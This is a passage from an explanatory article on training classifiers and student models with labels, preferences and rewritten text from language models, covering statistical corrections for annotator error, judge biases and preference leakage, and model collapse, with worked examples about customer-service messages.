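error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)].

P stands for the true probabilities of the labels, P_S for the annotator's and P̂ for the student's. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and E is an average over possible training sets. More labels shrink the second part by bringing the student closer to the annotator, but they don't shrink the first part because they don't bring the annotator closer to the truth. The first part doesn't always mean lost accuracy, because random flips move P_S away from P without changing which label is more likely.

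Lu and Smith then replaced some of the 7-billion-parameter model's labels with human ones. Replacing the lowest-confidence labels didn't raise accuracy on products, manifestos or tweets. Replacing the labels that changed when the prompt contained different worked examples brought accuracy on all four tasks to within about two points of training on human labels. Lu and Smith say in their introduction that neither method stabilised training, but in their results the second method did so on three of the four tasks. On manifestos, it raised the share of unchanged predictions from 30% to 82%. The paper doesn't report how many labels people had to replace, so it is hard to judge whether the method is worth the human labelling.

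These annotators were also weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger one should make fewer mistakes, but the company would still need to check whether those mistakes occur on the same kinds of messages.

### The media-bias classifier

A vote among annotators and a larger training set can make up for some of these problems. *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025) describes the media-bias experiment mentioned at the beginning, in which three open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters judged whether the wording of news sentences was biased. Each prompt included eight similar sentences with human labels and explanations written by GPT-4.

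The researchers trained one RoBERTa classifier on about 34,000 of the majority-vote labels and another on about 3,000 human labels from the BABE collection. To compare the two sources at equal size, they trained a third on 3,000 of the majority-vote labels. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which account for true and false positives and negatives. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The second test collection, BASIL, was new to all the classifiers.

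| Labeller or classifier | BABE | BASIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single annotator | 0.614 | Not tested |
| Majority vote | 0.639 | Not tested |
| Student, 34,000 model-made labels | 0.662 | 0.205 |
| Student, 3,000 model-made labels | 0.638 | 0.201 |
| Student, 3,000 human labels | 0.678 | 0.174 |

The large student scored higher than the vote that produced its labels, which can happen when some of the annotators' errors are random and the student averages them out. It scored 0.016 below the human-trained student, a difference too small to mean much on 1,000 test sentences, especially since Horych and colleagues trained each classifier only once. The human-trained student also had an advantage because the test sentences came from the same collection as its training data. When the two training sets were the same size, the gap on BABE was 0.040, so here it took about ten times as many model-made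 labels to come close to human ones.

Horych and colleagues conclude that model-made labels gave the better result on BASIL and report that the difference is statistically significant, but that claim is doubtful. About five in six of the sentences that either student model flagged were false alarms, and the reported precision and recall imply that the student trained on model-made labels made about 17% more errors in total than the one trained on human labels. The significance test they used, McNemar's, normally compares total errors, so a significant result would favour the student trained on human labels.

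They also edited sentences to test whether the models changed their labels only when they should. Inserting loaded words such as "shockingly" into neutral sentences should make them biased, and the large student passed this test 66% of the time, compared with 41% for the human-trained one. Replacing one minority group with another shouldn't change the label, but here the large student was right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the human-trained one. Its labels were also slightly less consistent when place names or pronouns changed.

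To test for the problem with informal English in the same way, the company could rewrite 200 formal hazard reports in slang, have a person confirm that they still report hazards, and count how many the student no longer flags.

In these two studies, model-made labels matched human ones on an easy task with balanced classes, and came close on a harder task with three annotators and ten times the data. They did clearly worse where some classes were rare. The hazard job has only two labels, like the film reviews, but hazards are rare, so the film-review result is a poor guide to what the company can expect.

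### Correcting a count with a small human sample

The company may also want to know what share of its messages report safety problems. Suppose an annotator labels 12% of all messages "yes". In a random sample of 500, it labels 62 "yes" and people label 47 "yes", because the annotator raised 20 false alarms and missed 5 hazards. It overcounted by 15 in 500, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected share is 9%.

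Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. For a share or an average, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ].

The first sum covers the N messages that have only a model's label, and the second covers the n messages that people have labelled too. For yes-or-no labels, f is 1 when the model says "yes" and Y is 1 when a person does. The 95% margin of error is

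1.96 × √(s²(f − Y)/n + s²(f)/N),

where s² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. In the example, s²(f − Y) is about 0.049, so the margin is almost exactly 2 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 9.4%, plus or minus 2.6 points. To get the margin down to 2 points without the model, people would have to label about 860 messages.

A later refinement, explained in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ in both sums. The estimate ignores the model's labels when λ = 0 and matches the formula above when λ = 1. It is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the company can pick one that keeps the margin of error small. The best weight here is about two thirds, which gives 9.1%, plus or minus 1.7 points, as precise as an estimate from about 1,140 human labels.

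The correction works even if the annotator's errors are systematic. As *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out, its validity comes from how the project draws the human-labeled sample, not from assumptions about the annotator's errors. The 500 messages therefore have to be a random sample that people have labeled correctly, and the company shouldn't have used them to improve the prompt.

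*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a way to correct estimates using several imperfect annotators and no human labels. The method fails if the annotators share a source of error that the analysis doesn't account for, which is a serious risk because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Correcting the training

A corrected count doesn't repair any individual label, so the classifier would still learn from the 12% the annotator marked "yes". Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same correction to the training penalty instead:

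L = (1/(m + n)) Σ_all ℓ(x, f(x)) − (1/n) Σ_human ℓ(x, f(x)) + (1/n) Σ_human ℓ(x, y).

Here ℓ is the penalty for the student's prediction on message x, measured against either the annotator's label f(x) or the human label y. The first sum covers all m + n messages, and the other two cover only the n messages that have human labels.

The usual approach is to replace the annotator's labels with human labels on the 500 messages that have them. That changes only 0.5% of the training data, so it has almost no effect on what the student learns. In the corrected version, the 500 messages represent all 100,000. If the annotator is always right, the last two sums cancel and the student learns from every message. If the annotator's labels are useless, the first two sums roughly cancel, because both are averages over the same kind of message, and the student learns from the human labels alone. The correction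 requires the human-labelled messages to resemble the rest.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on photographs and driving scenes, where it did better than ordinary training on a mixture of human and model-made labels. Labels on customer messages might be harder to correct, because a random sample of 500 messages would contain only about ten informal hazard reports, and what the student learns about such reports would depend on how those few people worded them.

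L also has no lower limit. If a person labelled a message "yes" and the annotator labelled it "no", L keeps falling as the student becomes more certain of "yes" on that one message. A large student could therefore lower L by memorising the 25 disputed messages. The company should keep some human labels out of training and stop training when the student's performance on them gets worse.

### Correcting a comparison

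Many projects use labels to compare groups, for example to find out whether one charger produces more hazard reports than another. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed *design-based supervised learning* for this purpose:

1. People label a random sample of messages. The chance π of choosing each message can vary, but the project has to know it, and it can't be zero.
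2. A second model, ĝ, learns from these labels to predict a person's answer from the annotator's label and other facts, such as the product. The project trains ĝ on some groups of messages and applies it to the others, so that no message helps to predict its own label.
3. Each message gets a corrected value, ỹ = ĝ + (R/π)(y − ĝ), where R is 1 if a person labelled the message and 0 otherwise.
4. The project runs its comparison on the corrected values.

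Suppose people label one in 20 of the messages that the annotator flagged and one in 200 of the others. For an unflagged message, ĝ might be 0.01. If a person finds that the message reports a hazard, its corrected value is 0.01 + 200 × 0.99 = 198.01. That value makes no sense as a label for one message, but the checked message represents 200 unflagged ones, and the averages are correct. Because the method allows π to vary, the company can have people check more of the messages it cares about.

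Egami and colleagues show why even good labels need correction. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals from uncorrected data contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real misinformation dataset, a model that was 78% accurate got the share of misinformation wrong by 9 points on average. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was only 57% accurate, the corrected estimate was only slightly better than the human labels alone, with a typical error of 4.9 points compared with 5.0.

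*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses design-based supervised learning to correct decade-to-decade trends for errors in the models' labels. The models predicted some labels too often and others too rarely, and their errors were correlated, so averaging several models could still have given biased trends.

### How few human labels are enough

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets with four annotators, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers used logistic regressions with four explanatory variables and repeated each experiment 250 times. On average, both methods came closer to the result from labelling everything by hand than using human labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a misinformation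 dataset it did worse than using human labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why. They tested only samples of at least 200 human labels, because the methods became unstable below that.

The thesis *Debiasing LLM Annotations in Low-Sample Regimes* studied those smaller samples, with 20 to 200 human labels, four yes-or-no tasks and five annotators. It reports that correction consistently reduced the error, even with 20 labels. The gains were largest and steadiest for simple shares and linear models. Logistic regression kept some bias however many labels were added, because with so few labels it needed a penalty that pulls its coefficients towards zero. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, since a single share is much easier to estimate than the five coefficients of a logistic regression.

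With 20 human labels, the margin on the company's 9% would be about 10 points. That is narrower than the 13 points from the human labels alone, but may still be too wide to be useful. The annotator and the human labelers disagree on 5% of messages, so there is also a 36% chance that they would agree on all 20 and the correction would be zero. A few hundred labels is a more sensible minimum for a rare hazard.

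### When the choice of annotator reverses the answer

Suppose 10% of the messages about charger A report hazards, compared with 8% for charger B. Charger A's customers are students, who write 80% of their hazard reports in informal English. Charger B's are mostly offices, which write only 10% that way. An annotator that finds 95% of formal reports and 30% of informal ones would find hazards in 4.3% of the messages about A and 7.1% of those about B, so the more dangerous charger would look safer. An annotator that understands slang would rank the chargers the other way around.

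In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues measured how often labels from a model lead to a different conclusion than labels from humans. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They then used both kinds of labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

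Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50%. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the tests found a difference where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The smallest models' labels reversed it in up to 16% of cases.

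Someone who wanted a particular answer could often get it by choosing the right model and prompt. At least one combination produced a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and at least one reversed the direction of the difference for 68% of the hypotheses where it was real. Prompt length and the use of examples had little effect on the average risk of a wrong conclusion, but a small rewording could still change an individual result.

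The 31% partly reflects how the researchers counted errors. If the human labels gave a p-value of 0.049 and the model's gave 0.051, that counted as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are nearly the same. The error rate was highest near the 0.05 threshold, but wrong conclusions also occurred far from it. On several tasks, the models' labeling errors did more damage than artificial random errors at the same F1 score, which suggests that the models' errors were systematic.

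High agreement with people offered only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half of the time. Passing the alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues didn't guarantee correct conclusions either, because the test doesn't check whether a model's errors differ between groups.

Baumann and colleagues found statistical correction less useful than its developers did. Correction brought false findings down to about the expected 5%, but it missed many more real differences than an uncorrected mixture of human and model-made labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, at about 20%. However, their datasets had at most about 10,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels covered at least a tenth of each one, and adding model-made labels could help less. Correction can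 help more in a job with 100,000 messages. The company can calculate the estimate with correction and from human labels alone, then see which has the smaller margin of error.

The company should choose its annotator and prompt before it compares the chargers, and report the result from every other combination it tries. If two reasonable annotators rank the chargers differently, people need to label a random sample of messages about each charger. Reliably telling a 10% rate from an 8% rate would take about 3,200 human labels per charger without help from a model, so a good annotator and a correction for its errors could save a lot of work.

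## Inherited preferences and lost variety

People can check a yes-or-no label against the message, but a choice between two acceptable replies often has no right answer. Suppose a judge model picks the better of two replies to each question, and the company uses those choices to train the student model that explains how to reset a router. If the judge nearly always picks the reply with bullet points, each choice looks reasonable on its own, but together they teach the student to use bullet points everywhere. The student also picks up the writer's habits from example answers, which may be so similar that it learns to write only a narrow range of replies.

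### How a judge's preferences reach the student

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In some pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used headings and bullet points and the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was nearly three times as long without being better. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

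| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who compared 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but the company can run the same test on any judge in an afternoon.

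Training can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Preference training usually assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r is an answer's score. If bulleted replies win 57% of otherwise equal comparisons, bullet points are worth log(0.57/0.43) = 0.28 points. In the standard theory behind DPO and similar methods, fully trained students multiply their original odds of using bullet points by exp(0.28/β), where β limits how far the student can move from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise about 17-fold. A student that used bullet points in half of its replies would then use them in 94%.

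In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how often models and people prefer answers that are longer, use lists or jargon, flatter the user, or are vague. They rewrote answers to add one of these features while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then compared models' choices with the majority choice of three people. Judge models picked the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Four reward models trained on a public preference collection disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs.

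In a sample of that collection, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, mostly because the models scored the jargon answer higher. Some of this bias may come from the base models, but the result fits the idea that training exaggerates small imbalances.

Some preferences of this kind are reasonable. In the same study, people's preference for lists was nearly as strong as the reward models', and numbered steps probably help someone reset a router. The company should therefore decide which features it wants before it corrects for any.

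To correct a preference, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. This lowered the reward models' disagreement with people to 32.5%. Soumik improved the judge instead, by giving it a scoring guide, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and showing it each pair in both orders, recording a tie if the verdicts differed. Agreement with human labels rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

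### Opinions in the labels

Class labels can also reflect a model's opinions. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open-weight models with 7 billion parameters label 280 tweets about abortion as "against", "favor" or "none". Human annotators labeled 67.5% of the tweets "against", while Mistral and Qwen each gave that label to 43.9% and Zephyr to 27.9%. All three models used "none" too often, so a classifier trained on their labels would make a set of tweets mostly opposed to abortion look divided.

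Kotte attributes this to a tendency to avoid strong positions. That may be right, but small models might also choose "none" when they can't interpret a tweet. Asking for safe and fair labels made Mistral's estimate worse, lowering it to 37.1%.

Zephyr and Mistral made opposite errors on offensive content. Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets, while Mistral labelled 60% of harmless tweets as hate speech. On the hate-speech task, Zephyr labelled 43.0% of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the right total, but only because the 32% of hateful tweets it missed balanced the 24% of harmless ones it flagged. A company that uses a model to flag abusive customer messages should therefore check both kinds of error, since a correct total can hide them.

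Models can also exaggerate a real pattern. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and model labels for political news articles. On partisan topics, the models correctly identified the direction of the link between an article's tone and its perceived ideology, but models without fine-tuning overstated its strength. A student model trained on those labels would probably do worst on balanced articles, where tone is a poor clue to ideology.

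In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how student models respond to training data with a known mixture of opinions. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and similar questions that divided people by education or religion. They then trained models on 11 versions of the data, with one group's answers making up from 0% to 100% of the examples.

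On reworded versions of the training questions, the models favoured the more common side more strongly than the data did. Part of this amplification arises because a model that always gives its most probable answer turns a 70% majority into 100%. But Liu and colleagues also found amplification in the full answer probabilities. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the amplification.

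Balanced data didn't always undo a leaning. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on an even mixture brought the models back to roughly equal agreement with both groups. DPO on the same mixture changed them little, and a strongly one-sided model needed data that leaned clearly the other way. Balancing the opinions before training is therefore easier. But balancing the visible opinions may not be enough, because Liu and colleagues' student models also acquired their teachers' leanings from data with no opinion questions.

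A model trained on the labels also inherits preferences from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words related to agency, such as independence and achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion, such as care and friendship. The base models already had the same leanings.

### Preference leakage

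To evaluate the student, the company may use a judge model to compare the student's replies with another model's. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that this test can be unfair when the judge is related to the annotator model that wrote the training answers.

In the experiment, a *generator* wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, a *student* trained on those answers, and a *judge* compared the student with another student. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each served as generator and judge. The students were copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B that had no earlier instruction training, which could have taught them another chatbot's habits.

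One comparison used two Mistral models, one trained on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Gemini's. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers received 55.1% of the wins when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini judged the same outputs. Each judge favored the model trained on its own answers.

The *preference leakage score* summarises the difference between judges. If W(A, B) is the win rate that judge B gives to the student of generator A, and m(A) is that student's average win rate with the two judges, the score is

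½ × [(W(A, A) − m(A)) / m(A) + (W(B, B) − m(B)) / m(B)].

GPT-4o's student averaged 45.95%, and GPT-4o rated it 19.9% above that average. Gemini's student averaged 54.05%, and Gemini gave it 63.2%, which is 16.9% above its average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. A score of zero means that judges gave their own students no advantage.

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the average scores on two sets of test questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

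| Models serving as generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage was large in four of the six pairings and practically absent in the other two. The three highest scores all involved Gemini, which also showed the strongest bias towards its own students on the 100 comparisons that people labelled.

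The researchers tested three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related:

- **They are the same model.** With GPT-4o and Gemini as generators and judges, the average score was 23.6%.
- **One inherits from the other.** Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on a judge's answers, had it write new answers, and trained another Mistral on those. The score was 19.3% when the new answers used the same prompts and 22.3% when they used different ones.
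- **They belong to the same family.** The score was 8.9% when closely related versions did the judging, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o's student. With older versions such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell to 2.8%.

The inheritance result matters most to companies that use open-weight annotators, because many of those models were trained on a hosted model's answers. The hosted model could then be biased towards a student model that was never trained directly on its text.

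Leakage inflates a student's scores because the student learns the generator's style along with the content, and the judge rewards that style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic habits, one score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges don't seem to recognise their own students' answers, which they identified no better than chance. But a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

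The leakage score was only 5.2% when the generators supplied preferences for DPO instead of example answers. The score rose steadily with the share of training answers that came from the related generator, with no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, probably because style doesn't change whether an answer is correct, and higher on writing questions.

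Evidence from public rankings is weaker. Li and colleagues found that AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on the website LMArena. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so this is consistent with a judge favoring models trained on a related model's output, but three models are too few to prove much.

### When judges prefer their own answers

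Leakage resembles *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Some of this can be justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference was correct. Harmful self-preference, where a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a right one, was most persistent on questions the judge answered badly.

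Another possible explanation is that a judge unable to solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer without favouring it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, it has no special preference for its own work.

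On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave 39.1% of its vote to its own inferior answers, only 6.8 points more than it gave to other models' inferior answers. Across experiments that repeated four earlier studies, only 51% of the self-preference findings remained statistically significant. Some judges do favor their own answers, but often by less than the original studies reported.

This objection applies less to the leakage experiments, because they compare two judges on the same answers. A difference in quality between the students should affect both judges' verdicts about equally, unless one judge is much better at detecting it.

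### Using an independent judge

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family than the annotator. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model, or a whole family, for evaluation and never using it in the systems under test. If the company had Gemini write the router replies, it shouldn't also have Gemini decide whether the student is ready.

However, no two large models are fully independent. Their developers train them on much of the same web text, which now includes other models' answers, and may not disclose what else they used. A judge from another company can therefore share the annotator's preferences. The leakage score would then be close to zero even if both judges overrated both students in the same way.

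Detecting shared preferences requires human raters. The company could show 300 pairs of replies to people who don't know which model wrote which, and have the judge rate the same pairs. If the judge prefers the student's reply in 60% of pairs and people prefer it in 50%, the student's apparent lead comes from the judge's bias. The margin of error on the human figure is about 6 points, so the test can detect a 10-point bias but not a much smaller one.

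Human comparisons can also help correct the judge. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on comparisons between models related to it and other models. The rate at which it wrongly favoured the related models was 17.8 points higher than the rate at which it wrongly rejected them. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial didn't help, but estimating its bias from similar human-labelled comparisons and correcting for it reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

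### Small models as rewriters

Even a fair judge can miss a lack of variety if it reads one answer at a time, because a thousand router replies may all be good and still begin with the same sentence. Some of the best evidence on whether variety matters comes from the Hugging Face experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, in which models rewrote web pages as training text.

In each experiment, the researchers generated about 10.5 billion tokens of rewritten text, mixed it with the same amount of original web text, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student on the mixture. They compared prompts, models and source texts by testing every student on 12 benchmarks. A student trained only on DCLM, the best of the ordinary web collections, averaged 13.77. Students whose data included rewritten mathematics problems, tables, question lists or tutorials averaged between 14.30 and 15.31.

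The table shows the results of the mathematics prompt for each size of rewriting model. The last two columns are for the 1.2-billion-parameter student.

| Size of rewriting model | Average, 1.2B student | Average, 6.2B student | School mathematics | Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 270M | 13.80 | 14.39 | 10.60 | 44.42 |
| 1B | 15.31 | 16.85 | 12.36 | 53.81 |
| 4B | 15.06 | 16.69 | 13.51 | 46.03 |
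| 12B | 14.68 | 17.06 | 13.96 | 43.39 |
| 27B | 14.76 | 16.69 | 14.30 | 42.08 |

Increasing the rewriter's size from 270 million to 1 billion parameters raised the average score a great deal, but increasing it further hardly changed the average. The 1-billion-parameter model's lead over the largest one comes entirely from the reading test. Scores on school mathematics, the subject of the rewritten text, rose with every increase in size, so the results don't show that small rewriters are better.

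### The less obedient rewriter

Model family mattered more than model size. Student models trained on text from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged 16.55 across four prompts, while those trained on text from Qwen 3 at the same size averaged 14.49. Yet Qwen followed instructions much better. In 1,000 outputs for the mathematics prompt, Qwen always supplied a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 supplied a complete solution only 68% of the time.

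Niklaus and colleagues attribute the result to *template collapse*, in which a model repeatedly produces nearly the same text structure. They counted the distinct ten-character openings among 10,000 outputs from each model.

| Model that rewrote the text | Student's average | Different openings | Correct arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 57.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 71.1% |
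| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 14.49 | 40 | 78.9% |

The best and worst models fit this explanation, but the ones in between don't. Gemma had almost as many openings as SmolLM2 but scored nearly as low as Qwen, while Falcon came second with only 476 openings. Across their experiments, Niklaus and colleagues found a real but weak correlation of −0.29 between rigid formatting and student performance. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically on rewriting tasks, which the researchers mention as a likely reason for its success. Variety probably helped, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of practice at rewriting.

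### Mixing in original text

Original web text added variety that the rewritten text lacked. Without the original text, the average fell from 14.45 to 13.12 for question lists, from 14.83 to 13.74 for tables, and from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials. For mathematics problems, it fell only from 15.31 to 15.20.

The researchers say that the original text mainly restored general language understanding, such as choosing a sensible ending for a story. But their detailed results show larger gains in reading comprehension for the question-list and tutorial formats, and in answering questions about tables for the table format.

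The exact proportions mattered less than including some of each. In a separate series with SmolLM2, the average rose from 15.1 with 10% synthetic text to 16.8 with 60%, then stayed almost level up to 90%. *BeyondWeb*, a study by the data company DatologyAI, also reports large gains from rewritten text but concludes that the best results require tuning many factors together. Niklaus and colleagues tried two BeyondWeb prompts in isolation, one for continuing a text and one for summarising it, and the resulting text did no better than ordinary web text.

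### Why rewriting is different from judging

A rewriting model starts with a page that already contains the facts. If the model makes an arithmetic mistake, the student model can still learn vocabulary, sentence structure and much of the content from the rest of the page. That may be why text from SmolLM2, which got 43% of its equations wrong, was still so useful.

A wrong yes-or-no label is no use for training the student. Variety in these labels has no value, since two identical messages should get the same answer. The company can choose varied messages to label, but its annotator should be as consistent and correct as possible.

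Hard reasoning is closer to judging, because one false step can spoil a long solution. The Hugging Face results provide some evidence of this. Mathematics scores rose with the size of the rewriting model, and the prompt that required planning worked best at 4 billion parameters. A company shouldn't choose a 1-billion-parameter model to write difficult diagnostic reasoning just because one was good enough for turning web pages into tables.

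### Model collapse

A student model may later label training data for other models. If each generation learns only from the previous one's output, rare material gradually disappears, a process called *model collapse*.

A bell curve shows how variety is lost. If you draw 100 random numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them, and repeat the process with the new curve, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. This happens because the variance is calculated from the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true average is. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. Statisticians can correct the formula to keep the expected variance constant, but the typical variance still falls at about the same rate, while rare large increases keep the average up.

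The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from that of the curve it was drawn from. After 100 rounds, the centre has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The last curve is narrower than the first and in the wrong place, although no single round introduced an obvious error.

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, and trained the next model on that. By the ninth generation of models, a passage about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their finding as the loss of rare events and a marked narrowing of the model's behaviour.

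Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment replaced the old data in every round, while real developers usually keep it. They instead added each generation's output to the original data and all earlier output. They proved that, in a linear model, this keeps the error below a fixed limit however many rounds follow, and they found consistent results in tests with small language models.

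The bell curve gives the same result. If each round adds 100 new numbers to the pool and fits the curve to the whole pool, round *t* shrinks the expected variance by only 1/(100t²), because the new numbers make up less and less of the pool. Those losses add up to less than 2% of the original variance, however many rounds are run. But after 100 rounds the pool is 100 times as large, and not every developer can afford to train on it.

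By 2026, most researchers in this dispute agreed that models collapse when they train only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this collapse inevitable and describes keeping real data as a way to reduce it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that it happens in a bell-curve model and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. In the example above, taking one of the 100 numbers in each round from the original curve would stop the expected variance from falling below about 66%.

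The papers disagree more about the effect of small amounts of synthetic data in a single round of training. *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports one-round experiments on large models, which found no such damage from rephrased web text mixed with natural text. Textbook-style text written by a model did show some of the predicted signs. These large-scale experiments are better evidence for someone planning a single training run, because they measure the outcome directly, but they don't show what would happen after many rounds.

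Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Some researchers use it for a decline over many generations until the model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it when a model does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a single round of training on synthetic data can cause collapse. In the Hugging Face experiments, the result for the synthetic collection Cosmopedia would probably count as collapse, since its average was 10.33, compared with 13.77 for DCLM. The result for the rewritten mathematics problems would not, because they beat DCLM even without any web text mixed in.

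The remedies are also hard to apply. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume a developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data or has labels to check it with. Someone who collects text from the open web may meet none of these conditions. Even data bought as human work may contain model output, because some crowd workers use chatbots to do their tasks.

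The company can't start a chain of this kind by labelling 100,000 real messages once, because customers wrote all the text. But the router student could start one if its replies go into the customer-service archive and next year's student trains on that archive. The company should mark model-written replies in its records and keep the original human-written replies in every later training set.

### Simple checks of variety

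Most checks of variety need a comparison, because no score is good or bad in itself. The company could take 500 synthetic router replies and 500 replies that its staff wrote to similar questions, and run these checks on both:

1. **Openings.** Count the different first five words. If 300 synthetic replies begin the same way and only 40 human ones do, the prompt or the model has imposed a template.
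2. **Repeated phrases.** Divide the number of different three-word sequences by the total number. Both samples should contain the same number of words, because the ratio falls as a text gets longer.
3. **Compression.** Save equal amounts of text from each sample and compress both files with an ordinary zip program. Repetitive text produces a smaller file.
4. **Length.** Compare the shortest and longest tenths as well as the averages. A set in which every reply has about 120 words will teach the student to write 120 words even when "hold the button for ten seconds" would do.
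5. **Rare cases.** Count replies about old router models, unusual faults and customers who have already tried the standard steps. These are likely to disappear first, and overall averages hardly register their loss.

These counts can miss replies that express the same idea in different words. The *Vendi score*, which Niklaus and colleagues also used, addresses this by comparing meanings. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates the similarity of every pair, with 1 for identical texts. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table of similarities divided by the number of texts, the score is

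exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

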